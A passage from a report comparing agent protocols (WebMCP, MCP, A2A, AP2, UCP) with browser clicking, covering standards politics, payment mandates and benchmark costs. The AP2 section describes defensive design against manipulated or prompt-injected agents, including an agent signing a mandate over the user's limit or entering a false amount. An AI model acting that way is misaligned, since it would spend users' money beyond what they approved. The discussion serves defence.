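| Finding the function | Open the site and look for a booking button | Open the site and get a list of tools from the browser | Contact a known server and request its list |
| Description | Labels and layout meant for people | Name, text and JSON Schema | Name, text and JSON Schema |
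| Permission | The user's login in the browser | The user's login in the browser | Usually an access token for the agent |
| Call | Clicks and typing | A tool call that the page's code carries out | A tool call that the server carries out |
| Result | Whatever appears on the screen | Data from the page's function, often with a change on the screen | Data from the server |

An agent can also combine WebMCP with clicking. If the restaurant has a tool for bookings but none for its floor plan, the agent can click on a table by the window and then call `book_table`. Such a booking would support both halves of the forecast.

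WebMCP's dependence on an open page has drawbacks. Chrome for Developers (2026) notes that an agent must visit a site to learn whether it has any tools, and that WebMCP is mainly for a browser with a person in front of it. It may work in a browser without a visible window, but Google didn't design it for that, so it suits an agent that helps someone on a restaurant's site better than one that runs errands overnight. Many restaurants also embed their supplier's booking form in their own page. Browsers block tools in embedded pages from other sites by default, so the restaurant has to add a permission before the supplier's form can register any.

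Google presents it as an advantage that the user can watch the tool work on the page, but WebMCP doesn't guarantee this. The restaurant's function could fill in the form on the screen and submit it, or it could send the booking directly and leave the page unchanged.

### Where WebMCP stands

WebMCP isn't yet a web standard. Engineers from Google and Microsoft edit the draft, *WebMCP*, in the Web Machine Learning Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body behind many of the web's standards. The draft is outside the W3C's formal standards track, but the W3C has considered adding it to the work of a group that can produce standards.

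*Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions that the draft's editors removed or replaced in the spring. The whole interface also moved from one part of the browser's code to another. A restaurant that had followed the draft in February would have had to rewrite its tools.

Site owners can already use WebMCP with real visitors by registering for an origin trial, in which Chrome turns on an experimental feature for their site. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) set the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in version 157. On 5 November, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed Chrome as running a trial, as well as Microsoft's Edge, and listed ChatGPT's desktop application as supporting the proposal. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gives 17 November as the end date of the Edge trial. In August, Southern's *WebMCP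 Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare had put WebMCP into live products.

Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the reasons Mike Wyrzykowski gave for the team. He argued that if an agent has trouble using a site, the page lacks information, and the remedy is to improve its HTML and ARIA, the labels that sites add for screen readers. This would help blind users as well as agents. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes his further point that a model still has to interpret a tool from its written description, and nothing guarantees that the description is true.

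W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records the review in which Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the main contacts for WebMCP, answered the case for better HTML. The TAG is the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which advises on the design of the web. Farolino pointed out that Apple's Siri operates Mac applications through functions their developers declare, even though Mac applications are known for good accessibility. Idan Levin, whose company has published a benchmark of browser agents, added that better labels make a page easier to understand, but the agent still has to click, wait and look again. Levin argued that if HTML described every action with its inputs and effects, it would amount to WebMCP under another name.

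Each side is right about some sites. A restaurant booking is a form with five fields, so good labels, or the attributes that turn a form into a tool, would give an agent most of what it needs. A photo editor has no form to label, and Farolino cited adding an overlay to a picture as an example of a task that forms can't express. Safari's objection is stronger for the many commercial sites that already neglect accessibility, because blind visitors gain nothing if the owners write tools for agents instead of labelling their buttons.

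The TAG shares this concern, but its members haven't agreed on a verdict. In an interim comment on 26 October, they acknowledged that browsing can be slow and brittle and that WebMCP addresses this. They also warned of a separate "web for agents", with functions that people can't reach by ordinary means. Some members want the version for HTML forms finished before the JavaScript version ships. The TAG also suggested a new name, perhaps "Tools", because WebMCP borrows the form of MCP's tools but doesn't use MCP's messages. Before finishing the review, the members plan to consider the position of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla has been negotiating changes with the editors, and Farolino reports that it supports the JavaScript version.

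The TAG only advises, so Google could release WebMCP in Chrome without its approval. If Apple continues to refuse to support WebMCP in Safari, the iPhone's default browser, agents working there couldn't use a restaurant's tools and would have to click through its pages.

### Agent2Agent

MCP and WebMCP connect an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. An agent that accepts A2A messages publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and the kind of login it requires. Another agent can then send it a message, which may start a task. The task has a status, such as working, waiting for input or completed, and can stay open for hours or days.

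Suppose the restaurant has its own agent, and the user's agent requests a table for four on Friday at half past seven, with room for a wheelchair. The restaurant's agent might reply that the only suitable table is free at eight and offer that instead. The `book_table` tool has no field for wheelchair access, so it couldn't handle this request unless the restaurant had added one.

A2A and MCP overlap. An MCP tool can also ask for more input, an MCP extension covers long-running tasks, and a restaurant could put an agent behind an MCP tool without disclosing it. For an ordinary booking, A2A would add a second model that could misunderstand the request, with little benefit to either side.

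### What doesn't count as a protocol

Site owners also offer software things that are easy to confuse with a protocol. A protocol should let an agent complete the booking, and its rules should work unchanged at a restaurant that the agent's makers have never dealt with.

| What the restaurant offers | Can an agent book with it? | Do the same rules work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| A private API | Yes | No |
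| Schema.org markup | Not by itself | Yes |
| An llms.txt file | No | Yes |
| An MCP server | Yes | Yes |

Each private API needs its own connection, even if its owner publishes the documentation. An MCP server is often a thin layer over such an API, and it translates standard messages into the company's own.

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011. Site owners use it to label facts in a page's code, such as a restaurant's opening hours, its cuisine and whether it takes reservations. An agent can learn from these labels that the restaurant opens on Fridays, but not whether a table is free at 7.30. A site can also use the vocabulary's "reserve" action to give a web address for making a booking, but that address often leads to an ordinary booking page, where the agent has to click.

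An llms.txt file is a plain text guide to a site for language models, usually a list of the site's main pages with a short description of each. The developer Jeremy Howard proposed the format in 2024. The Model Context Protocol's documentation, which includes *Key Changes* (2026), has such a file. A restaurant's llms.txt file could direct an agent to the booking page, but the agent couldn't make a booking through the file.

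Some cases fall between browsing a page and using a protocol. For example, an agent could study the page's code, write the message that the "Reserve" button normally sends, and send it without touching the form. The agent would then be using the site's private API. This isn't page browsing, because the agent skips the controls meant for people. Although the message travels over HTTP, it isn't a protocol in Pichai's sense either, because the field names belong to one site, whose owner never offered them to agents and may change them at any time.

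Suppose the restaurant adds the WebMCP attributes to the same form. An agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the form, and the server may receive the same message as before. This time the agent has used a protocol, because the site owner has declared the function under published rules that any agent can follow. The restaurant might not be able to tell the difference from its records of incoming messages, which makes it hard to count how many bookings arrive by each route.

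An MCP server can also operate a browser. A member of the TAG noted in September that Chrome, Firefox and Safari each have one. An agent could send MCP calls to such a server, and the browser would open the restaurant's page and click through the form. Pichai's forecast is about how agents reach websites, so this booking counts as page browsing even though the agent used MCP to control the browser.

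## How an agent buys something through a protocol

A restaurant risks little when it accepts a booking from an agent, because a mistake only leaves a table empty for an evening. A shop that ships a pair of shoes on an agent's request can lose both the shoes and the money, because a customer who never ordered them can ask the bank to reverse the charge. A tool call could include a size, an address and a card number, but it wouldn't prove that the card's owner had agreed to buy this pair at this price.

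AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that online payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a site they trust. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the loss could fall on the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the bank that issued the card. Each will want evidence of what the user authorised.

### What the mandates contain

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that evidence. It had more than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes login standards, and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. PYMNTS reported that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 further, together with a similar framework from Mastercard.

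The protocol is built on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The signature is a code made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the agent sends it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money, and the agent sends it to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, which holds the user's card details. *Agents of Commerce* and other descriptions of the first version list three mandates called intent, cart and payment, and these older names are still used.

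The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to do all the checking.

### Buying with the user present

If the user is at the screen, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart and asks to check out. The merchant returns a signed checkout, which lists the items and the total.
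2. The agent drafts both mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider. The provider checks it and returns a payment token, which stands in for the card number and is tied to this purchase.
4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
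5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and signs a receipt for the payment. The merchant signs another for the order.

Both mandates include a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. A thief who stole a Payment Mandate couldn't use it for another order, because the hashes wouldn't match.

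| Party | What it sees | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| User, on the trusted surface | Items, total and payment card | Both mandates |
| Merchant | Items, total and Checkout Mandate | The checkout and the order receipt |
| Credential provider and card network | Payee, amount, card and a hash of the checkout | An error receipt, if it refuses |
| Payment processor | Payment token and Payment Mandate | The payment receipt |

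The card network can therefore approve a payment without learning that it was for shoes. It may also receive a signal that an agent took part. The bank can still ask for an extra check that the user has to complete, such as a confirmation in its app.

Either the user or the agent operator can sign a mandate. In the first arrangement, the user signs with the key of a digital credential issued by a party that merchants trust. In the second, the operator signs with its own key after the user approves. If Google signed a mandate this way, the merchant would be relying on Google's assurance that the user had agreed, which could matter in a dispute between the user and Google.

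AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that a conventional web checkout can often replace this whole procedure if the user approves the final order in person. Mandates are more useful when the user is no longer there to approve the order.

### Shoes for under $120

Suppose that a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes as soon as they cost less than $120, and then goes to work. There is no final order to approve yet, so the user approves "open" mandates, which set conditions for a later purchase. A simplified open Payment Mandate could look like this:

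```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 11999 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
      { "id": "shop_1", "name": "Example Shoes" },
      { "id": "shop_2", "name": "Sample Sports" }
    ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
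  "exp": 1796342400
}
```

The amounts are in cents, so "under $120" becomes a maximum of 11,999. `allowed_payees` limits the purchase to two shops, and `payment.reference` ties the payment to the open Checkout Mandate. `cnf` contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use the mandate. `exp` makes the mandate expire at the end of 3 December 2026 UTC. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish. Its sample mandates last an hour, which is far too short for someone waiting for a sale.

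The open Checkout Mandate lists acceptable products by their identifiers, which are often a shop's stock numbers. An agent asked for "some comfortable shoes" therefore first has to turn that request into a list of specific products. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm.

Two days later, Example Shoes offers the pair for $115. The agent opens a checkout, and the shop adds $9 for shipping, bringing the signed total to $124. The limit applies to the final payment, so the agent's software should compare 12,400 cents with the limit of 11,999 and refuse to sign the "closed" mandates, which authorise one specific order. AP2's guidance is to run this check in ordinary code before the agent can use its key.

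If a faulty or manipulated agent signs anyway, the merchant wouldn't catch the problem, because it checks only that the product and the shop are on the list, and both are. But the agent must get a payment token before it can complete the order, and the credential provider has to compare the amount with the limit before issuing one. The provider should refuse and return the error `invalid_mandate`, which ends the attempt. If the provider can't tell whether a condition holds, it should instead return `unresolved_constraint`, which allows the agent to bring the user back to approve the order directly.

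The agent could also enter a false amount, $115, in the Payment Mandate. The credential provider might accept this, because it receives only a hash of the checkout and not the total. The merchant's payment processor, the next safeguard, has to verify that the token authorises payment for this checkout, so a token for $115 shouldn't pay for an order of $124.

After a refusal, the agent can try the other shop. If Sample Sports charges $112 plus $6 for shipping, the total is $118 and the purchase can go ahead. The agent must wait for the first refusal before it presents the mandate again, or it might buy two pairs. The agent could instead tell the user about the $124 offer and ask for new approval.

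The limit protects the user only when the payment goes through AP2. If the agent could also open the shop's website in a browser with a saved card, it could click "buy" at $124 without showing a mandate.

### What a mandate can't settle

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. Similarly, if the pair of shoes at Sample Sports is non-returnable, the purchase passes every check even though the user might have refused those terms. The Legal Context Protocol, a newer standard, records the terms an agent accepts and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them.

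AP2's records can show what each party saw, but they don't determine who pays. The protocol leaves dispute procedures to others and provides evidence for the card networks, which set the liability rules. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) criticizes this in its headline, which calls the protocol "no help" when an agent buys something unapproved. The criticism is too harsh for the $124 shoes, which AP2 should block. It is fairer when a purchase satisfies the mandate but isn't what the user wanted. For example, if the agent misunderstands the request and drafts a limit of $150, the only safeguard is for the user to read the screen before approving it.

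### The shopping around the payment

AP2 covers authorisation and payment, but a shop and an agent must also agree on how to describe products, build a cart and report shipping costs. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with retailers and released in January 2026, covers these steps. Unlike MCP, UCP gives every shop the same checkout fields. Shops can use the two together by sending UCP messages over MCP.

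A merchant first publishes a profile of what its system supports. In an example from Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol*, the agent supports checkout and delivery, while the merchant supports both of those and discounts. They use the features they share and choose a payment method, such as Google Pay or Shopify's Shop Pay.

The agent then opens a checkout session. The payment company Adyen says its system checks stock at this point and works out tax and shipping with the merchant, which would raise the total from $115 to $124. Under Google's instructions for merchants, the merchant's system must return an `out_of_stock` error if the last pair has just sold.

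AP2 is an optional part of UCP. Once both sides have agreed to use it, Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires the merchant to sign the price and items, and any attempt to complete the order without mandates must fail. So an agent can't get around the $120 limit by leaving out the mandate.

Google advises merchants to use UCP to sell inside AI Mode and the Gemini app, and to add AP2 if they want agents to buy while the user is away. Its agentic checkout feature also buys on a store's own website when the user asks. Google's shopping products therefore already use both routes in Pichai's forecast.

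### Universal Cart

Universal Cart is Google's main consumer product built on UCP. Google announced it in May 2026 in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*. It holds products from several retailers, tracks price drops and flags incompatible products, such as parts for a home-built computer. The shopper can pay with Google Pay or move the items to the merchant's site. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) describes this move as a one-way handoff.

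In both cases the merchant remains the merchant of record, or seller of record, which means it legally makes the sale and has to handle refunds. EconoTimes' *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (2026) reports that the merchant also sends the order confirmation and provides support. But Google keeps the cart, so it can see what the shopper considered at rival stores and may know more about the customer's shopping than the merchant does.

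### The protocol from OpenAI and Stripe

OpenAI and Stripe developed a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), for a ChatGPT feature called Instant Checkout. When the feature launched in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would start with US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and soon extend to more than a million Shopify merchants. The developer quochuydev writes in *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)* that ACP uses single-use, time-limited payment tokens and leaves settlement and refunds to the merchant.

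| | UCP in Universal Cart | AP2 | ACP in Instant Checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Cart, checkout and order updates | Authorisation and payment | Product listings and checkout |
| Who runs the checkout | The merchant's system prepares the order; the shopper pays through Google or on the merchant's site | Outside its scope | The shopper pays inside ChatGPT; the merchant's system takes the order |
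| Seller of record | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant |
| Customer relationship | Merchant handles support; Google keeps the cart | Outside its scope | Merchant handles refunds; the shopping conversation stays in ChatGPT |

Under all three, the merchant remains the seller and so handles returns and complaints. The main dispute is over where the shopper pays, because a retailer can use its own checkout to suggest other products or offer loyalty membership.

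### Take-up

OpenAI abandoned the first version of Instant Checkout after about six months. In March 2026 it confirmed a report by The Information that it would move purchases to retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify's president had just told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. The Keyword quotes OpenAI's explanation that the feature lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that ACP seemed likely to survive in other kinds of transaction.

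Besides the shortage of merchants, the low rate of completed purchases was a problem. Walmart found that shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT completed a purchase about a third as often as those who clicked through to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The two groups may have wanted to buy different things, so the checkout may not account for the whole gap. Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush offered two broader explanations in Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns: keeping prices and stock accurate across tens of millions of products is very hard, and shoppers prefer checkouts they already trust.

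Google has an advantage on both counts because it already has a vast product catalogue and a familiar payment service. It planned to launch Universal Cart in the US in the summer but didn't release it until 15 October, in Search and the Gemini app. Nike, Sephora, Target, Walmart and merchants on Shopify are among the sellers that support checkout. Canada, Australia and the UK are next to get Universal Cart. Constantin links the EU's absence from the list to a July fine, €460 million of which was for favouring Google's own services in search results.

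Support for UCP, an open standard, is also spreading through the software that shops use. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* describes how merchants can connect to any platform that uses the protocol, but names Google as the first live one. For now, a merchant that adopts UCP through Salesforce is mostly getting a way to sell on Google. A checkout that many shops support may also have few users, as OpenAI's experience with Walmart suggests.

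Google's agents began making purchases for more users in November. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app's task mode can now pay by card in the US, using tokens from Visa and Mastercard. Newsroom America mentions spending caps and files the news under AP2. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google Wallet is also gaining a page where users can review Gemini's purchases. Google promised in May to bring AP2 to its own products within months, and capped payments with network tokens are consistent with that plan. But card networks can issue tokens without AP2, so the new feature is only weak evidence that shoppers are using mandates.

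## Whether protocols scale better than clicking

A restaurant booking took 15 steps through the restaurant's page and four requests through MCP. If protocols scale better, as Pichai claims, savings like this should add up as agents do more tasks on more sites. Experiments since 2024 mostly confirm that structured calls are faster and cheaper than clicking. The evidence that they succeed more often is much weaker. On a small site, the savings may never cover the cost of adding a protocol.

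### The argument and the main objection

The case for protocols has five premises:

1. A structured call takes fewer steps than clicking through a page.
2. It costs less computing, because the model doesn't have to read the page again after every click.
3. It fails less often, because there is no calendar to misread or button to miss.
4. It survives a redesign. The booking message stays the same when the restaurant moves its "Reserve" button.
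5. One shared standard replaces many custom connections.

The first four could also be true of a private API. Only the last requires a protocol, and simple counting supports it. Suppose there are 20 agents and 1,000 sites, each with its own API. Connecting every agent to every site takes 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 custom links. With a shared standard, each agent and each site implements the standard once, for a total of 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 implementations. Adding an agent then takes one more implementation instead of 1,000 more links.

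This count assumes that everyone picks the same standard. If the agents and sites split evenly among five incompatible ones, the same 1,020 implementations connect only 4,000 of the 20,000 pairs. Agent operators can fix this with 80 more implementations. If every agent supports all five standards and every site supports one, 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 implementations connect all 20,000 pairs.

The main objection is that browsing pages doesn't need any connections. An agent that can use web pages can try all 1,000 sites on the day it is released, and most agents will need this ability anyway for sites that never adopt a protocol. The realistic alternative to 1,020 implementations is therefore often none, so a protocol has to justify the work of implementing it by doing each task better or more cheaply.

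### The first comparison

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares clicking with API calls on the same tasks. The tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a map service, a forum and GitLab, where programmers store and share code. One agent clicked through the pages using the accessibility tree, while the other wrote short programs that called the sites' APIs. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

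The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks and the API agent completed 29.2%. One task was to count the changes a particular user had made to a project. The browsing agent kept scrolling through a long list until it ran out of steps, while the API agent found the answer with three lines of code.

The advantage depended heavily on what each API could do. On GitLab, whose API has 988 functions, the API agent completed 43.9% of tasks and the browsing agent 12.8%. On the shop's administration pages, the browsing agent did slightly better. The forum's API had only 18 functions and no way to vote on a post. When the researchers added 13 more functions, the API agent's success rate on forum tasks rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a sample of 100 tasks from the whole benchmark, half were impossible through the APIs alone.

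The API agent also cost about $1.20 per task, compared with $0.10 for the browsing agent, because its instructions included long lists of API functions. It took almost as many steps, 7.8 on average against 8.4, because it spent most of them reading documentation, correcting errors and checking results. The browsing agent was also a weak baseline, since Agent Workflow Memory, another browsing agent of the time, completed 35.5% of WebArena. The study is good evidence that an API helps when it covers the task, but the API agent's costs contradict the second premise.

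### Steps, computing and time

Later experiments support that premise much better. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated electronics shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product across all four shops or completing a purchase. One agent clicked through the pages. Another used MCP tools, which each shop defined differently. A third used NLWeb, an extension of MCP that lets a site take questions in ordinary language and return answers in the Schema.org vocabulary. The fourth searched a prebuilt index of the shops' pages and called functions directly to make purchases. The table gives averages over four models.

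| Route | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Search index | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

The clicking agent averaged 23 steps per task and took nearly five times as long as the MCP agent. NLWeb used about half as many tokens as MCP, perhaps partly because every shop returned its products in the same format. The search index did best, although it isn't one of the two routes in Pichai's forecast. An index would work well for a restaurant's menu but badly for its table availability, which can change by the minute.

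Differences in search may explain part of the gap in completed tasks. The MCP and NLWeb shops had a search that matched products by meaning, while the clicking agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box. A shop could improve that search box without adopting a protocol.

The most direct test of WebMCP is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), which covers 49 tasks on eight sites and 2,352 attempts. The company compared WebMCP with agents that used screenshots, the accessibility tree, or the DOM and screenshots together. Tasks done through WebMCP were three to 11 times cheaper and three to four times faster. The cost advantage grew with the length of the task, from six times for questions of one or two steps to almost 12 times for transactions of eight to 15 steps. A clicking agent has to process the page again at every step, while a tool returns a short result.

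One task, much like the restaurant booking, required the agent to book a haircut with a named stylist at the earliest free time and enter the customer's contact details.

| Model and route | Successful attempts | Time | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, screenshots | 6 of 6 | 44 seconds | 36,923 | $0.122 |
| GPT, WebMCP | 5 of 6 | 11 seconds | 9,390 | $0.013 |
| Claude, screenshots | 6 of 6 | 117 seconds | 176,110 | $0.388 |
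| Claude, WebMCP | 6 of 6 | 15 seconds | 13,635 | $0.029 |

The company has an interest in these results because its website promotes a plugin called webmcp-kit, according to Ora's *nekuda.ai WebMCP audit* (2026). But the saving is probably real, because the reason for it is simple and the experiment by Steiner and colleagues, who work at a university, found a result in the same direction.

Tests outside the browser show a similar difference in speed. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents that click on a desktop with Claude Code, which controls programs by typing commands. On 343 tasks that suited both methods, Claude Code averaged 141 seconds per task, while GPT-5.4 averaged 288 seconds by clicking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622. But both clicking agents completed more of the tasks than Claude Code.

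### Failure rates

Whether structured calls fail less often than clicking depends mostly on whether someone has built the right tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested four models on 729 tasks across three business platforms, GitLab, ServiceNow and ERPNext. Each model tried every task in three ways: by clicking in a browser, by using existing public MCP servers, and by writing commands that called the platform's API directly.

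The browsing agents completed 69% to 80% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the agents that called the API directly completed 73% to 79%. The MCP agents completed only 33% to 39%. The MCP server for ServiceNow had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required something that none of the tools could do. One MCP agent that had to order an iPad found the product but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead.

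Missing tools were only part of the problem. On the 444 tasks for which suitable tools existed, the MCP agents completed just 52% to 60%, compared with 70% to 79% for browsing. A tool for creating a record might accept a few details, while the platform's own API accepts dozens. Similarly, the `book_table` tool has no field for wheelchair access.

Bechard and colleagues then replaced the long list of tools with a single general one that could send any request to the platform's API. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each. The same model completed 72.2% by clicking, at $3.29 each. Structured messages therefore worked well, and the narrow tools caused most of the failures. MCP allows a general tool like this, but the model then has to know or work out each platform's API, so the shared standard helps less.

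Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, reached a similar result on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best clicking agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. When the researchers filled gaps in the available commands, the command-line agent completed 69.3%. They used the benchmark's own checks to decide what to add, so that figure is close to a best case. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that command-line agents beat clicking agents by 27 to 47 percentage points on phones, but the comparison used a set of 45 tasks called the "CLI-Advantage Suite".

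When both routes offer the same operations, the difference in success can be small. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave Gemini models identical controls through a screen and through an API for unusual tasks, such as finding a destination in a simulated building. The results differed by no more than four percentage points in each of the four sets of tasks, and each route was ahead in two. Aggarwal and Welleck expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well either way, though perhaps at different costs.

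WebMCP had the highest success rate in the nekuda test, at 97% of attempts against 84% to 94% for the other methods. Its failures were concentrated in a task that required the agent to buy a T-shirt without creating an account. All 21 WebMCP attempts at this task failed, whichever model made them, while GPT succeeded in all six of its attempts with screenshots. The shop's tools were probably at fault, and an agent limited to those tools had no way around the problem. In the haircut task, however, none of the 15 attempts to click through the site with screenshots alone produced a full list of the business's services, while every WebMCP attempt did.

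Clicking can also work better when the request is vague. In the shopping experiment, GPT-5 completed 60% of vague tasks by clicking and 47% through MCP. One such task was to find compact keyboards suited to remote work.

### Redesigns

None of these experiments changed a site's design and reran the tasks, so the evidence on redesigns is indirect. Bechard and colleagues say that long chains of clicks are sensitive to interface changes, but they didn't measure the effect.

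Protocols change as well. A restaurant may have to update its tools when a new version of MCP comes out or when its booking rules change. Protocols are probably still more stable than web pages, because a site has good reason to keep its message format the same and no such reason to keep its layout. But this advantage is likely smaller over agents that click, which look at the page afresh each time, than over the fixed scripts people used before.

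### Too many tools

*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) reports that loading a full list of tool descriptions uses 2,000 to 55,000 tokens. The upper figure is about as many as a whole page of HTML uses in the WorkArena tests. If the agent starts with just two tools, one for looking up other tools and one for calling them, the initial load falls to about 170 tokens.

Long lists of tools can also make an agent less successful. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to a benchmark of desktop tasks. Agents could click or call a tool at each step, and they normally received only the tools for the application they were using. With that shorter list and a limit of 15 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of the tasks. With all 158 tools, it completed 15.5% and used tools less often. Merely shuffling the shorter list raised its score to 22.7%. Even with the full list, the model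 did much better than the 7.4% it completed by clicking alone.

Tasks that required combining several tools were especially hard. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 16.7% of the time with tools and never by clicking alone.

*The Tool Illusion* (2026) used WebArena to test three systems that give browsing agents extra tools. The tools generally increased the number of tokens used per task, most of all in the system with the largest tool library. Only WALT, which offers a few fairly simple tools for each site, reduced the number of steps.

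Two tools from one restaurant won't confuse an agent, but tools from thousands of restaurants could, unless the agent loads each restaurant's tools only when it needs them. WebMCP works this way by design, since its tools belong to the open page.

### Agents that use both routes

Agents that can use both APIs and clicks often do better than agents limited to one. Song and colleagues also tested an agent that could switch between the two, and it completed 38.9% of WebArena's tasks, almost ten percentage points more than the API agent. In one task, which was to delete a product's negative reviews, it found the product's address through the API, then opened the page and deleted the reviews by clicking, because the API had no function for deleting them.

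In *OSWorld-MCP*, tools helped most when the model was bad at clicking. With a limit of 50 steps, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 13.3% to 27.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 40.1% to 43.3%, though they also saved Claude almost five steps per task. Models have become much better at clicking since then, and the 86.0% that Yutori lists for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified leaves little room for tools to raise the success rate. For the best models, the main benefit of tools is now more likely to be lower cost.

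Choosing between the API and clicking for each task could still help a lot on some platforms. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks through the API that it couldn't solve by clicking, and 51 by clicking that it couldn't solve through the API. One of the tasks that favoured clicking was to act as another user, which an administrator can do in two clicks. The API agent found what looked like the right function and got a success message, but nothing happened because the change depended on browser cookies.

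Bechard and colleagues calculate that an agent would solve 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks if it always picked the route that worked. Their actual mixed agent solved 72.1%, slightly fewer than with either route alone. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, including filtering jobs that took 30 to 50 browser actions and would have needed only a few API calls. Claude Opus 4.6 chose between the routes better and solved 83.0%, compared with 77.6% using only the browser and 79.1% using only the API. The researchers recommend using the API by default and opening the browser only for the kinds of task that need it.

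### The break-even point

A site owner deciding whether to add a protocol has to compare a fixed cost with a saving on each task. Let F be the fixed cost of adding the protocol and n the number of tasks that agents will do on the site. Let b be the cost of a successful task by browsing and p the cost of one through the protocol. Browsing costs n × b in total, and the protocol costs F + n × p. The protocol is cheaper when

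F + n × p < n × b

which rearranges to

F < n(b − p), or n > F / (b − p).

If F is $5,000 and each task costs $0.10 less through the protocol, the protocol pays for itself after 5,000 / 0.10 = 50,000 tasks. A saving of $0.10 is realistic because the haircut booking with GPT cost about that much less through WebMCP.

The costs have to be per successful task because an agent may need several attempts. If an attempt costs $0.35 and succeeds 67% of the time, an agent that keeps trying will spend about 0.35 / 0.67 = $0.52 per success. The table applies this adjustment to results from the experiments and keeps F at $5,000. The nekuda figures are rougher than the others because they start from median costs.

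| Test and model | b, by clicking | p, by structured call | Tasks needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nekuda, haircut booking through WebMCP, GPT | $0.122 | $0.016 | 47,000 |
| nekuda, all tasks through WebMCP, Gemini | $0.023 | $0.004 | 270,000 |
| Steiner and colleagues, carts and checkout through MCP, GPT-5 | $0.52 | $0.30 | 23,000 |
| Steiner and colleagues, carts and checkout through MCP, GPT-5 mini | $0.09 | $0.12 | No saving |
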